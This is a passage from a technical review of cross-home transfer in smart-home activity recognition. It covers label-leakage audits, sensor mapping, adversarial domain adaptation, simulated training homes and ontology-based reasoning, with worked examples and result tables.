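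They used ten CASAS homes, hh101 to hh110, and divided the recordings into 45,969 episodes of 50 events. One rule labeled an episode "sensor degradation" if the same sensor fired repeatedly, almost exactly two seconds apart. Another labeled it "occupancy conflict" if there was motion after the resident left home and before they came back. A third rule, for outside doors opened between 2 and 4 a.m., matched only three episodes, so they left it out of the main score.

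Each episode had 13 general features, such as its duration and the number of events in each room, and three more that counted the patterns named in the rules. The researchers ran leave-one-home-out tests with gradient-boosted trees, a classifier that combines many small decision trees.

| Features | Macro F1 | F1, sensor degradation | F1, occupancy conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.936 | 0.978 | 0.935 |
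| Without the two-second count | 0.598 | 0.282 | 0.802 |
| Without the away-from-home count | 0.703 | 0.992 | 0.154 |
| Without all three rule counts | 0.383 | 0.274 | 0.109 |
| All 16, but with shuffled labels | 0.263 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.936 in unseen homes, but lost most of that score when it no longer had the counts used to produce the labels. The score fell in every home, by between 0.298 and 0.671. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, scored 0.921 with the counts and 0.383 without them, so the choice of classifier made little difference. The classifiers did well in new homes because they had relearned the rule that produced the labels in every home.

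The audit shows that these labels aren't enough to tell whether the two-second count is useful. A failing sensor might fire in that pattern, but the rule marks 31.7 percent of all episodes as sensor degradation, so it may well include sensors that work normally. For example, motion in an "empty" home could come from a visitor or a cat.

More principled rules had the same problem. Saydirasulov and colleagues repeated the audit on appliance power data from another home, with labels based on published thresholds for standby power and unusual consumption. Removing the features used in the thresholds lowered macro F1 from 0.963 to 0.445, and the remaining advantage over shuffled labels was not statistically clear. An arbitrary rule based on the refrigerator and furnace was just as easy to learn, scoring 0.980.

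Correct labels didn't guarantee transfer either. On simulated heating and cooling equipment, where the researchers knew each fault, a classifier's macro F1 was 0.840 when training and test data came from the same simulation runs and 0.332 when the researchers held out entire runs for testing. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.029 to 0.372, so its confidence also became unreliable. The test was severe because some held-out runs contained the opposite fault from the training runs, such as a valve stuck open instead of closed.

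The tests of Idea have a related weakness. Kodeswaran and colleagues created each fault by deleting all of a sensor's later events, then tested Idea, which is designed to notice missing events. They did not have enough suitable data to test sensors that keep sending inconsistent values, so the results don't show how well Idea would detect a stuck sensor or one that a robot vacuum had turned to face the wall.

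## Mapping sensors and adapting features from one home to another

To use a recognizer in a new home, researchers first have to convert the new sensors' readings into inputs it can accept. Dhekane and Plötz divide the methods into two groups. Some match each sensor in one home with a counterpart in the other, while others turn the readings from both homes into shared features without matching individual sensors. More recently, researchers have added training data from simulated homes. Most of the detailed tests of mapping and shared features date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

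### Mapping by hand

The simplest mapping replaces each sensor's name with a category that exists in both homes, such as its type, function or room. Cook's 2010 test used rooms. Van Kasteren, Englebienne and Kröse grouped sensors by location and function, then paired similar ones. Someone has to assign the categories, but doing so requires no recordings from the target home.

Shared categories don't make the source home's probabilities correct in the target home. Rashidi and Cook, in *Activity Recognition Based on Home to Home Transfer Learning*, report that in 2008 van Kasteren and his colleagues transferred only the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. This was cautious, because people in most homes probably wash up after eating, whatever sensors are installed.

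In 2010, van Kasteren and his colleagues used source houses to learn a *prior*, a starting estimate that data from the target house then refines. Suppose that a kitchen motion sensor fired in 5 percent of relaxing windows in the source houses, and that the prior has the weight of 100 windows. The new home is open-plan, and the sensor fires in 12 of its first 20 relaxing windows. The updated estimate is

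(5 + 12) / (100 + 20) ≈ 0.14,

while the new home's data alone would give 12/20 = 0.60. A prior with the weight of only 10 windows would give (0.5 + 12) / (10 + 20) ≈ 0.42.

Having several source houses helps to set this weight, because a single house can't show how much the sensor's firing rate varies from home to home. If the rate varied widely among them, the prior should count for little. If nobody has labeled the 20 windows, the program must also use the same doubtful probabilities to estimate which of them the resident spent relaxing.

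### Matching activities as well as sensors

Rashidi and Cook automated more of the process in 2010. Their method still needs a room tag for every sensor, but it automatically finds which activities and sensors correspond.

In the source home, the program merges all examples of an activity into one template, which stores the sensors involved, the rooms, the usual start times and the duration. A template for eating can have three start times, one for each meal. The program then discards sensors that contribute little to predicting the activity, which reduced the average template from 32 sensors to about two.

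The target home has no labels, so the program starts a new segment whenever events move to a different room and groups similar segments into templates. It compares templates on start time, duration, rooms and sensors. For rooms, the similarity is

(number of rooms the two templates share) / (number of rooms in either).

Next it estimates how well each pair of sensors matches, with a starting score of 1 if they are in the same kind of room and 0 otherwise. It then updates the sensor-pair and activity-pair scores in turn. A sensor pair's score moves toward the average similarity of the activities that use those sensors, and an activity pair's score moves toward the average of its best sensor matches.

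Suppose each home has a contact sensor on a cabinet, and the match between the two sensors starts at 1 because both are in kitchens. The source home's sensor appears only in "taking medicine", and the target home's sensor appears only in an unnamed template whose similarity to "taking medicine" is 0.6. If each update moves one score halfway toward the other, the sensor match falls to 0.8 and the activity match then rises to 0.7. Finally, each target template takes the label of the source activity it matches best. That label applies to all the events in the template, so an ordinary recognizer can train on them.

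Rashidi and Cook tested this on all six pairings of three apartments. They used three months of labeled source data, 1 to 14 days of unlabeled target data and at most one day of target labels. With three unlabeled days and no target labels, the program found only seven or eight templates per apartment, although the annotators had used eleven activity labels. It labeled 83 percent of the templates correctly when moving from a larger apartment to a smaller one, and 67 percent in a less favorable case. Each template accounts for 12 to 14 percentage points, so the two results differ by little more than one template.

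The method also dropped some activities entirely. In two apartments, the residents ate at irregular times and places, so no sensor passed the selection step for eating. The method dropped taking medicine from one apartment for the same reason. Rashidi and Cook present this as a way to avoid mapping very irregular activities, but it would leave a care service without two of the activities it most needs to recognize.

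The experiments do not include a recognizer moved without any mapping or one trained on the target apartment's own labels, so they show that the transfer is possible but not how much it helps. It could still save annotation time, since an expert needed at least an hour to annotate one day of data from these apartments.

### Searching for a mapping

Feuz and Cook removed the need for room tags by searching for a mapping from target sensors to source sensors, using one day of labels from the target apartment to find a good one. The source home's trained classifier can then label the new data without retraining. When several target sensors map to the same source sensor, the program adds their counts.

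If the source home has *n* sensors and the target home has *m*, and the program can match each target sensor to any source sensor or ignore it, there are (n + 1)ᵐ possible mappings. For two apartments with 24 sensors each, that is about 3.6 × 10³³. One of Feuz and Cook's methods is a genetic algorithm, which starts with 118 random mappings, then recombines and randomly alters the better ones for 100 generations. Another chooses the best match for each target sensor separately.

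Their fastest method doesn't test mappings on the classifier at all. It looks for sensors with similar average counts during each activity. The similarity of source sensor *x* and target sensor *y* is

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1 − |mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(y)| / maxᵢ),

where mᵢ is a sensor's average count in windows of activity *i*, N is the number of activities, and maxᵢ is the highest such average for that activity in either home.

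In an invented example with two small homes, Home A has separate rooms and Home B is a studio where one sensor covers both the kitchen counter and the sofa.

| Sensor | Cooking | Relaxing | Sleeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: kitchen | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A: living room | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| A: bedroom | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B: stove | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B: counter and sofa | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B: bed | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the stove sensor and home A's kitchen sensor, the similarity is

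(1/3) × [(1 − 4/8) + (1 − 1/6) + (1 − 0/3)] ≈ 0.78.

The other similarities follow in the same way, with the best match for each sensor in bold:

| Sensor in home B | A: kitchen | A: living room | A: bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | **0.78** | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Counter and sofa | 0.61 | **0.82** | 0.33 |
| Bed | 0.28 | 0.29 | **0.89** |

The recognizer still fails with these matches, even though they look sensible. An average cooking window in home B has four stove events and four from the counter and sofa, which the mapping turns into four kitchen and four living room events. Suppose home A's classifier chooses the activity whose average counts are closest. The distance to cooking is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the distance to relaxing is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6, so the classifier labels the window "relaxing".

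None of the 4³ = 64 possible mappings for the three target sensors gives all three average windows the right label. Relaxing gets the right label only if the counter-and-sofa sensor is mapped to the living room, and then cooking gets the wrong one. A classifier trained on home B's own labeled day would easily separate cooking from relaxing, because the stove sensor fires only during cooking.

In Feuz and Cook's tests, all three methods matched or beat two baselines: mapping by hand according to room, and a classifier that received only the time and day of the week. The genetic algorithm did best and took longest, but on average even it did worse than a classifier trained in the target apartment.

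Combining source apartments worked better. Feuz and Cook mapped the target apartment separately to each source apartment, ran all the source classifiers, and trained another classifier on their outputs, a technique called stacking. With one day of target labels, this beat a naive Bayes classifier trained on the target apartment's own data, for which they had 30 labeled days. Most of the improvement came from the first seven source apartments.

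That is the strongest result here for mapping, but it compares a group of classifiers with a single simple one, so part of the gain may come from combining classifiers rather than from other homes' data. The comparison also omits a classifier trained only on the same day of labeled data, which is the alternative an installer would have.

Yu, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal search mapping among sensors in heterogeneous smart homes*, narrow the search for a mapping by choosing a source home similar to the target and grouping the sensors in both homes by their properties. They then use a small amount of target data to evaluate the possible mappings, and a neural network adapts the mapped data. On CASAS data, they report accuracy 7 to 10 percent higher and F1 scores 6 to 11 percent higher than existing methods. The comparison is with other transfer methods, so it doesn't show how close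 the method comes to a recognizer trained on the target home's own labels.

### Training features that hide the home

The network in that last step belongs to a family of methods called adversarial domain adaptation. These methods need labeled data from the source home but only unlabeled data from the target home. They train three networks together:

- F turns a window from either home into a list of features.
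- C predicts the activity from those features.
- D predicts which home the window came from.

D learns to identify the home as accurately as it can. F and C learn to minimize

L = L_activity − λ × L_home,

where L_activity is C's error on labeled source windows, L_home is D's error, and λ sets their relative importance. Because of the minus sign, F improves its own score when it makes D's task harder. If training succeeds, D can do no better than guess, so the features no longer reveal the home. The hope is that what remains, such as evidence of heat and movement around a stove, indicates the same activities in both homes.

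This fails when the residents divide their time differently. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both homes, C must predict each activity equally often in both. Suppose it labels a share *q* of windows "cooking", while the true shares are p₁ in one home and p₂ in the other. Its error rates are then at least |q − p₁| and |q − p₂|, so

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The Aruba and Milan data show how large this effect could be. Cooking makes up 35 percent of the cooking and relaxing data points in Aruba and 56 percent in Milan. With perfectly matched features, the error rates in the two homes would add up to at least 21 percentage points. A recognizer that made no mistakes in Aruba could therefore be at most 79 percent accurate in Milan on these two activities. In practice D rarely fails completely, so the loss may be smaller, but stronger alignment pushes the recognizer toward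 this limit.

Researchers can compensate by weighting source windows so that each activity becomes as common as it is in the target home. But this requires knowing the target home's activity frequencies, which are hard to estimate without labels. A variant called CDAN also gives D the predicted activity, so that it compares the homes activity by activity. This works only if most of the predictions are already right. If C has confused cooking with relaxing in the new home, the adaptation can reinforce the error.

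Other methods build a shared feature space from the homes' structure. *Enabling Machine Learning Across Heterogeneous Sensor Networks with Graph Autoencoders* (2019) uses floor plans to represent each home as a graph of its sensors, then compresses the graphs into features of a common form, so that an activity recognizer trained on one home's features can accept another's. It was tested on only five single-resident CASAS homes, with their activities merged into 13 labels. *Enabling Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation in Multi-inhabitants Smart Home Activity Learning* (2022) tested transfer on only three single-resident CASAS datasets and one with several residents.

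### Homes that exist only in a simulator

Simulation avoids the shortage of labeled homes, because the program that generates the sensor events can also label them with the virtual resident's activity. In 2023, Bouchabou and colleagues proposed a digital twin, a virtual copy of one specific home. *AgentSense* (Leng, Thukral and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates many homes, none of them a copy of the target home.

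The language model GPT-4o mini generates a profile of a fictional resident, including age, job, health and habits. It then generates that person's schedule for a given day of the week and breaks each activity into steps, such as walking to the fridge and opening it. The VirtualHome simulator carries out these steps and records events from virtual motion, door and appliance sensors. With 18 residents in 22 homes, this produced 250 days of data and 3,266 labeled activities.

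The language model also translates each activity into the target dataset's labels. In one example, a resident makes coffee and toast and sits down at the kitchen table. The model labels this "Eating" for Aruba, "Breakfast" for Cairo, "Kitchen Activity" for Milan, "Meal Preparation" for Kyoto7 and "Cooking" for Orange4Home. This translation handles labeling differences that no sensor mapping can correct, and it requires only the target's list of activities.

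Leng and colleagues trained a network first on the virtual data, then on labeled data from the real home. The baseline is the same network trained only on the real-home data. The next table gives scores in percent for the version without time information.

| Home | Accuracy, real data only | Accuracy, virtual and real | Macro F1, real data only | Macro F1, virtual and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
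| Aruba | 91.0 | 93.2 | 64.0 | 72.2 |
| Milan | 90.1 | 92.0 | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| Cairo | 69.0 | 75.6 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Kyoto7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 52.5 | 56.1 |
| Orange4Home | 82.4 | 85.2 | 21.6 | 41.8 |

Macro F1 improves much more than accuracy, which suggests that the simulated examples mainly help with rarer activities. The unchanged Kyoto7 accuracy may be a copying error, since its standard deviation is also identical while both F1 scores changed. When the network had only 5 percent of the real data, the simulated examples raised macro F1 by about 10 percent in Aruba and as much as 45 percent in Kyoto7.

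These gains are over target-only training, which few transfer methods beat. But Leng and colleagues trained every network in the comparison on labeled windows from the home where they tested it. The experiment therefore measures how much simulation adds to a home's own labels, but not how accurate a network would be in a home without any.

In a further test in Aruba, data from one virtual resident on one day of the week in one home, generated repeatedly to reach the same volume as the full set, raised macro F1 from 64.0 to 68.4. Adding the other homes, days and residents raised it to 72.2. So slightly more than half of the improvement came without variety in homes, days and residents, which should matter most in an unfamiliar home.

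The simulation is also simpler than a real home. Its residents live alone and never receive visitors. Its motion sensors detect movement within five metres, whereas many of Milan's cover a circle one metre across. Leng and colleagues describe detection as depending only on distance, so a virtual sensor could apparently fire when somebody moves behind a wall.

For a new installation, they suggest filming a walk through the home, building a 3D copy of it and generating data in the copy, so that a recognizer could work from the first day, but they did not test this. Even if the copy matched the rooms perfectly, the resident and their habits would still be invented.

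### Negative transfer and the choice of source home

Data from another home can also make a recognizer perform worse in the target home than it would have without that data, a problem called *negative transfer*. In the example of the prior, weighting closed kitchens heavily kept the estimate for an open-plan home at 0.14, when the home's own data suggested 0.60. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) warns that negative transfer can occur when the training homes have little in common with the target, for instance because of an unusual layout or cultural differences in what the home contains.

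A home with no labels has no recognizer of its own to compare with a transferred one, but the transferred recognizer can still do worse than a trivial program, as DeepCASAS did when moved from Milan to Aruba.

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a source home in advance. Dhekane and Plötz describe an index based on the positions, types and number of sensors the homes share. A more comprehensive version adds the number of residents and their routines. Another approach trains a classifier to tell the two homes' data apart. One common distance of this kind is

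d = 2 × (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the classifier's error rate. If it can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it always identifies the home, the distance is 2. This requires no activity labels, so an installer could calculate it after a few days. But the distance could be 0 even if the same readings indicate different activities in the two homes.

Evidence is mixed on which similarities between homes matter for transfer. Thukral and colleagues say that transfer between Aruba and Milan is relatively easy, largely because the two homes are similar. Yet the best source for Milan in their DeepCASAS tests was Cairo, a two-resident home without door sensors. The label sets differed between those tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give little support to choosing a source home by its floor plan alone.

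Rashidi and Cook found that transfer from a larger apartment to a smaller one worked better than the reverse. They suggest this is because the smaller apartments lack some spaces, such as a workspace. A recognizer from a small home may have been trained without any examples of that room or the activities in it, whereas one from a large home can leave those categories unused.

Feuz and Cook's mappings matched target-only training when they used the best source for each apartment, but finding that source required labels from the target. Feuz and Cook leave open how to predict the best source and avoid negative transfer. Stacking partly avoids the need to choose a source, because the final classifier can learn from one labeled day which sources are reliable.

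### Recent comparisons

Ye and colleagues note that research on moving recognizers between buildings remains less developed than research on moving them between people in the same building. *TRACE* reports one of the newest cross-home comparisons with ambient sensors, covering six transfers among Aruba, Milan and Kyoto7. The other recognizers' scores fell sharply, and TRACE did best in all six. It uses a language model to check a recognizer's output against the time of day, recent activities and the resident's usual routine, rather than aligning the homes' features. It therefore works best with a description of that routine, but it needs no new activity labels.

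*Floorplan-Context-Aware Cross-Environment Human Activity Recognition from mmWave Radar Point Clouds* (2026) tests adaptation more directly, using radar instead of motion and door sensors. It compares a recognizer moved without changes, two adversarial methods, further training on target labels, and its own method, which uses the floor plan. These include both baselines often missing from the smart-home studies.

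However, the adaptation data consist of the first 20 percent of each recording, and that portion always contains all ten activities, which may not happen in a real home. Rashidi and Cook couldn't find templates for all eleven of their activities in three days of data, partly because housekeeping was rare. One of their residents did it only once a month, so a system adapted during the first week could have no example of it.

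## Hand-written activity knowledge compared with learned models

Sensor mapping and domain adaptation both begin with data from another home. Researchers can do without this data if they write down what each activity involves. People nearly everywhere make tea with a cup, hot water and tea, so a description in those terms should hold in any kitchen. Bouchabou and colleagues give another example, brushing teeth, which people do differently but with much the same objects, usually in a bathroom, in the morning and before bed.

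Researchers usually write such descriptions as an ontology, a formal account of activities, objects, places and their relations that a program can draw conclusions from. Chen and Nugent (2009), in *Ontology‐based activity recognition in intelligent pervasive environments*, argued that ontologies make expert knowledge easy to add and reuse. Chen, Nugent and Okeyo, in *An Ontology-based Hybrid Approach to Activity Modeling for Smart Homes*, contrasted ontologies with learned models, which need a large labeled dataset for every activity before they work at all.

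### How a reasoner recognizes tea-making

Chen, Nugent and Okeyo define an activity mainly by the objects it involves. Their entry for making tea has slots for a container, a tea bag, hot water, milk and flavoring. It can also hold a start time, a duration and an order of steps, but these describe only how a particular person makes tea. Someone who always has English tea at 10 a.m. with skimmed milk gets a personal profile, while the general entry stays the same.

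The entries form a hierarchy, and each one inherits the requirements of the entry above it. A simplified version looks like this:

| Activity | Is a kind of | Also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activity | Activity | Presence in the kitchen |
| Making a drink | Kitchen activity | A container |
| Making a hot drink | Making a drink | Hot water |
| Making tea | Making a hot drink | Tea |
| Making coffee | Making a hot drink | Coffee |

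Milk is not a requirement here, because a resident who drinks tea black would then never count as making tea.

An installer connects these entries to a home by stating which object each sensor detects. The plug on the kettle detects use of the kettle, for instance, and the kettle supplies hot water. On an invented morning, the reasoner would then proceed as follows:

| Time | Event | New fact | Most specific activity |
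|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10:00 | Kitchen motion | In the kitchen | Kitchen activity |
| 08:10:06 | Cup lifted | A container | Making a drink |
| 08:10:20 | Kettle switched on | Hot water | Making a hot drink |
| 08:11:45 | Tea caddy opened | Tea | Making tea |

The program needs no labeled data to recognize an activity. After each event, it combines the facts so far into a description, such as "something in the kitchen with a cup and hot water". It then looks for the most specific activity that *subsumes* the description, meaning that anything that fits the description must also fit the activity.

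The intermediate labels are useful in themselves. If the tea caddy has no sensor, the program stops at the label "making a hot drink", which is vague but true. A classifier trained only on tea and coffee would have to pick one of them.

However, strict logic handles noise badly. If the kettle's event is lost, the description never meets the requirement for hot water, and the program stays at "making a drink" even after the tea caddy opens. If the resident moves the caddy to reach the coffee, the same description satisfies both tea and coffee. The program must also work out which events belong together, since a cup lifted at eight and a kettle switched on at eleven may be unrelated. Chen, Nugent and Okeyo group events using a time window that grows or shrinks according to the timing of the events and the expected length of the activity.

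### The laboratory and the smart home

*A Knowledge-Driven Approach to Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2011) reports one of the best-known scores for ontology-based reasoning. The system recognized 94.44 percent of activities on average and took 2.5 seconds for each. The tests took place in a research laboratory and consisted of "ADL use scenarios" (activities of daily living), which suggests the researchers set the tasks in advance. A score from one laboratory is weak evidence that the ontology would work in an unfamiliar home.

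Riboni, Pareschi and colleagues (2011), in *Is ontology-based activity recognition really effective?*, noted that earlier evaluations had covered only computational matters, not whether the approach was effective. They tested its effectiveness on activity data from a smart home. Existing ontological methods did worse than learned ones, mainly because they could not reason about time. After they added simple temporal reasoning, the ontological method was about as effective as one based on a hidden Markov model. They call these results preliminary.

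### Activity knowledge from the web

Writing the entries by hand takes work, so some researchers use programs to collect them instead. According to Chen, Nugent and Okeyo, such a program retrieves recipes or instructions and extracts the phrases that connect activities with objects. Wyatt, Philipose and Choudhury published an early system of this kind in 2005.

Suppose that 80 of 100 web instructions for making tea mention a kettle, compared with 5 of 100 for making a sandwich. A program could then treat a kettle event as 16 times as likely during tea-making as during sandwich-making. But such counts depend on what people write, and people leave out what seems obvious. The counts also include nothing about the particular home. If the resident boils water on the stove, the kettle figure is useless, and the stove figures will probably favor cooking over making tea.

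Riboni, Sztyler and colleagues raise this objection in *Unsupervised Recognition of Interleaved Activities of Daily Living* (2016). Their own method derives the links between objects and activities from a description of the actual home.

### Ontologies that constrain a probabilistic model

In their running example, the home has sensors on the stove, the silverware drawer and the freezer. The ontology states which activities each object can serve, and the program divides each sensor's evidence equally among them:

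| Activity | Stove | Silverware drawer | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a hot meal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Preparing a cold meal | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Making tea | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

The ontology also includes a rule that a hot meal requires a cooking instrument. Since the stove is the only one in this home, the reasoner infers that every hot meal must include a stove event. If the resident opens the drawer and the freezer but doesn't use the stove, hot and cold meals have equal support in the table. The rule excludes a hot meal, so the program labels the activity as a cold one.

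A Markov logic network then combines the table with the rules. It gives each possible explanation *x* of the day's events the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) ),

where wᵢ is the weight of rule *i*, nᵢ(x) is the number of times the explanation satisfies that rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Breaking a soft rule, such as "events close together in time belong to the same activity", only makes an explanation less likely. Breaking a hard rule excludes it.

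The program assigns every event to one performance of an activity, and performances can overlap in time. It can assign the kettle events before and after a phone call to making the same cup of tea, but it can't assign one event to two activities. Chen and Wang (2013) used a more purely knowledge-driven approach and extended ontological recognition to both interleaved and concurrent activities.

Riboni and colleagues tested their 2016 method on 21 people doing the eight interleaved tasks in the CASAS apartment. They compared it with the hidden Markov model from the original 2009 study and with a version of their method that took the sensor-activity table from labeled data. The scores are F1, and the last row is the unweighted average across all eight tasks.

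| Task | Hidden Markov model | Table from labeled data | Table from ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the medication dispenser | 0.656 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| Watering plants | 0.285 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Watching a DVD | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.811 |
| Cleaning | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.574 |
| Average of eight tasks | 0.700 | 0.810 | 0.781 |

Without any labeled examples, the ontology version beat the hidden Markov model on five tasks. The two right-hand columns allow a more direct comparison because they differ only in the source of the table. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from the cleaning task. Both versions average 0.81 on the other seven tasks, so the hand-written links were as good as learned ones there.

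However, this apartment suited the method. It had sensors on objects, the water supply and the phone, and the researchers knew which eight tasks to expect. One of their rules for watering plants checks for water use followed shortly by presence near the plants. They also chose at least one rule weight by experiment, and someone writing an ontology for an unknown household would have no such experiments to rely on.

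The system in this test processes events after they are recorded, for example at the end of each day. In *POLARIS*, Riboni reports a later version that also works in real time, with essentially the same accuracy.

### The same ontology in a patient's apartment

Riboni and colleagues then used the same ontology in a real home, where a woman with mild cognitive impairment lived alone. Eleven sensors recorded her for 55 days. Because of her condition, she did things in many different and sometimes unexpected ways.

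For cooking, the ontology version reached an F1 of 0.752, almost the same as the 0.757 of an earlier classifier trained on labeled data. For taking medicine, it scored 0.831, compared with the classifier's 0.946, mainly because no sensor was strongly tied to that activity. Estimates of how long the resident cooked were wrong by 21 minutes on average, which matters to a health service that tracks cooking time.

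The system could not recognize eating. The only evidence for it was a presence sensor near the table, which also fired during other activities, so the reasoner had no sensor that was specific to eating. The researchers left eating out of the scores, which hides a serious gap.

### What somebody has to write for each home

The ontology in these two tests contains 235 classes and 59 properties. Riboni and colleagues extended it from an existing one, which took a researcher skilled in the ontology language one day. That compares well with labeling, which took at least an hour for each day of data in Rashidi and Cook's apartments.

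Somebody still has to describe each new home by listing the sensors, the object or place each one detects, the activities to monitor, and facts such as "the stove is the only cooking instrument". Without the ontology, an expert would have to judge every combination of sensor and activity separately, which in the CASAS apartment means 70 × 8 = 560 judgments.

Hand-written descriptions of activities can also go out of date. If the resident buys a microwave and nobody updates the description, the program will still require a stove event for every hot meal and will misclassify meals cooked in the microwave. A dead stove sensor causes the same kind of error for meals cooked on the stove. Both errors are systematic, and more data won't correct them unless the program can revise its rules.

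Motion sensors are a more basic obstacle. In the CASAS apartment, the reasoner discarded 45 of the 70 sensors, mostly motion sensors, because it found no significant link between them and the eight tasks. In a home with only motion sensors, the tea example would stop at its first row, "kitchen activity". The statement that tea needs a cup and hot water also holds in the Cairo and Milan homes, but no sensor there detects either.

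Unusual behavior is also hard to interpret. Riboni and colleagues found cases in which people seemed to prepare soup without water, or picked up the phone without making a call. They suspect that sensor errors explain the soup cases. But if the person has dementia, making soup without water could be a mistake that a monitoring service should report. A written description of the activity at least makes the missing step visible, but it doesn't show why the step is missing.

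The researchers themselves question whether one ontology can cover every home and every way of doing an activity. Civitarese, Bettini and colleagues later improved recognition in a system of this kind by occasionally asking the residents questions.

### Short descriptions in three recorded homes

Azkune and Almeida (2018), in *A Scalable Hybrid Activity Recognition Approach for Intelligent Environments*, argue that such detailed ontologies limit the method's generality. Their system, HARS, uses short "expert activity models" that list only an activity's minimum actions, typical duration, usual start times and locations. HARS first searches the home's unlabeled data for frequent patterns, using the activity-discovery program by Cook and colleagues, and then finds the models that best explain each pattern. The score for a match is

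θ = 1.3 A + 0.1 D + 1.5 S + 1.0 L,

where A, D, S and L measure how well the actions, duration, start time and locations fit, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The fit of the actions is

A = (shared actions / actions in the pattern) − (model actions missing from the pattern / actions in the model).

Consider an invented resident who works nights and eats breakfast at 7 p.m. The pattern contains the fridge, the plate cupboard and the grocery cupboard. The breakfast model lists these three actions, so A = 1. The dinner model also lists the pan cupboard, so A = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Both models fit the kitchen perfectly. Without the duration term, which has too little weight to change the result, the scores are:

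- dinner: 1.3 × 0.75 + 1.5 × 1 + 1.0 = 3.475
- breakfast: 1.3 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 + 1.0 = 2.3, assuming that a start time so far from the expected one adds nothing

If a resident who works night shifts eats breakfast in the evening, HARS would label the meal "dinner", although the actions fit breakfast better. An expert who knew about the night shifts could change the breakfast model's start time in a minute, but someone would have to ask the resident about their schedule, and ask again whenever it changed.

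Azkune and Almeida tested HARS on van Kasteren's Houses A and C and on a third home with 76 sensors and 21 activities. For the two van Kasteren houses, they compared its results with published scores for naive Bayes, hidden Markov models, semi-Markov models and conditional random fields. They describe its performance as comparable, although HARS used no labeled data for its matching step and the learned models were trained on labeled data from the same house.

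The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the researchers chose the four weights while exploring the data from Houses A and C. The third home is a better test of the weights because the researchers kept them unchanged there, though they still wrote new models for its activities.

HARS also handles "Other" by labeling events "None" if they belong to no frequent pattern or share no action with any model. In House A, this rule correctly assigned no activity to a walk from the bedroom to the toilet and back, for which the resident had annotated none. The rule would also label any activity too rare to form a frequent pattern "None". USMART, an earlier system by Ye, Stevenson and Dobson, left unlabeled periods out of its evaluation because nobody can specify the necessary conditions for doing nothing in particular.

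### Learning what the expert left out

Experts can't anticipate every activity, so Chen, Nugent and Okeyo treat the first ontology as a starting point. After a period of use, their program collects the event sequences that match no activity in it and replaces each specific object with its type, so that "English tea bag" and "India tea bag" both become "tea". It then compares sequences as Rashidi and Cook compared rooms, dividing the number of object types two sequences share by the number that appear in either. It groups sequences only if their similarity is exactly 1, meaning they contain the same object types. If a group occurs at least once every two days on average, the program proposes it to a human expert as a new activity.

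Because the method requires a perfect match, small variations can make it miss a regular activity. Suppose the ontology has no entry for making tea, and the resident adds sugar to only half the cups. A cup with sugar involves a container, tea, a kettle, milk and sugar, and a cup without sugar involves the other four. Their similarity is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, and the program treats them as different activities. If each version occurs every third day, neither occurs often enough to reach the threshold, even though the resident makes tea on two days out of three.

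Azkune, Almeida and colleagues (2015) extend existing activity models in *Extending knowledge-driven activity models through data-driven learning techniques*. Their program uses an incomplete model to find clusters of actions that represent the activity, then learns from these clusters which other actions the resident tends to include. It learned all the complete models it was meant to learn, but also some false ones that an expert would have to remove.

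The test used real users' input, and software may have simulated difficulties such as noisy sensors. *A Hybrid Evaluation Methodology for Human Activity Recognition Systems*, from the same group, describes such a procedure, in which people answer surveys about how they do activities and a program generates labeled sensor data from their answers. If the 2015 test worked this way, the perfect score shows that the method can recover what people reported, which may differ from what they do at home.

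### What each side can claim

The best argument for hand-written knowledge is that it works without labeled data. In the patient's apartment, it recognized cooking about as well as a classifier trained on labels. It should help most with rare activities, for which a learned model has few examples. An expert can also read and correct an entry, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

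DeepCASAS averaged 49 percent accuracy in its cross-home tests, but this is weak evidence for hand-written knowledge. Most of the sensors in those four homes detect only motion, so an ontology of objects would have had little data to use. The successes of hand-written knowledge come from homes with sensors on cupboards, appliances and taps.

One argument for learned models is that experts don't know how often a resident does each activity. In the example home with a stove, a drawer and a freezer, a stove event followed by a drawer event fits tea and a hot meal equally well. A model trained on a resident who makes tea five times a day and cooks once would favor tea. Learned models can also use motion patterns that nobody would think to describe, as the results for cleaning show, and they cope better with missing events. But frequencies and motion patterns are among the things that change most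 from home to home, so a model that learned them elsewhere may do worse than one that treats tea and hot meals as equally likely.

Published comparisons don't settle the dispute, because the learned models in them usually had labels from the test home. No study seems to have compared the two approaches in a home that neither had labels from. Existing data would allow this test. One researcher could write an ontology for Milan from its sensor list and floor plan, without seeing the recording, while another trained a recognizer on Aruba with the sensors renamed by room. Both systems would then label the same continuous stream from Milan, including "Other".

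### Newer sources of activity knowledge

Saydirasulov and colleagues designed an ontology that translates each home's sensor names into common terms before diagnosing faults. The prototype gives no diagnosis if its confidence in the translation is below 0.5, which is a sensible precaution in an unfamiliar home. But the researchers have implemented only part of the reasoner, and the scores in their audit are not evidence that the ontology itself helps with transfer.

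*TRACE* criticizes ontologies because they require manual work and take a lot of computation as activities and circumstances multiply. It instead relies on a language model's common sense to judge, for example, whether someone sitting at the dining table is more likely to be eating, working or reading, so nobody has to write an entry for each case.

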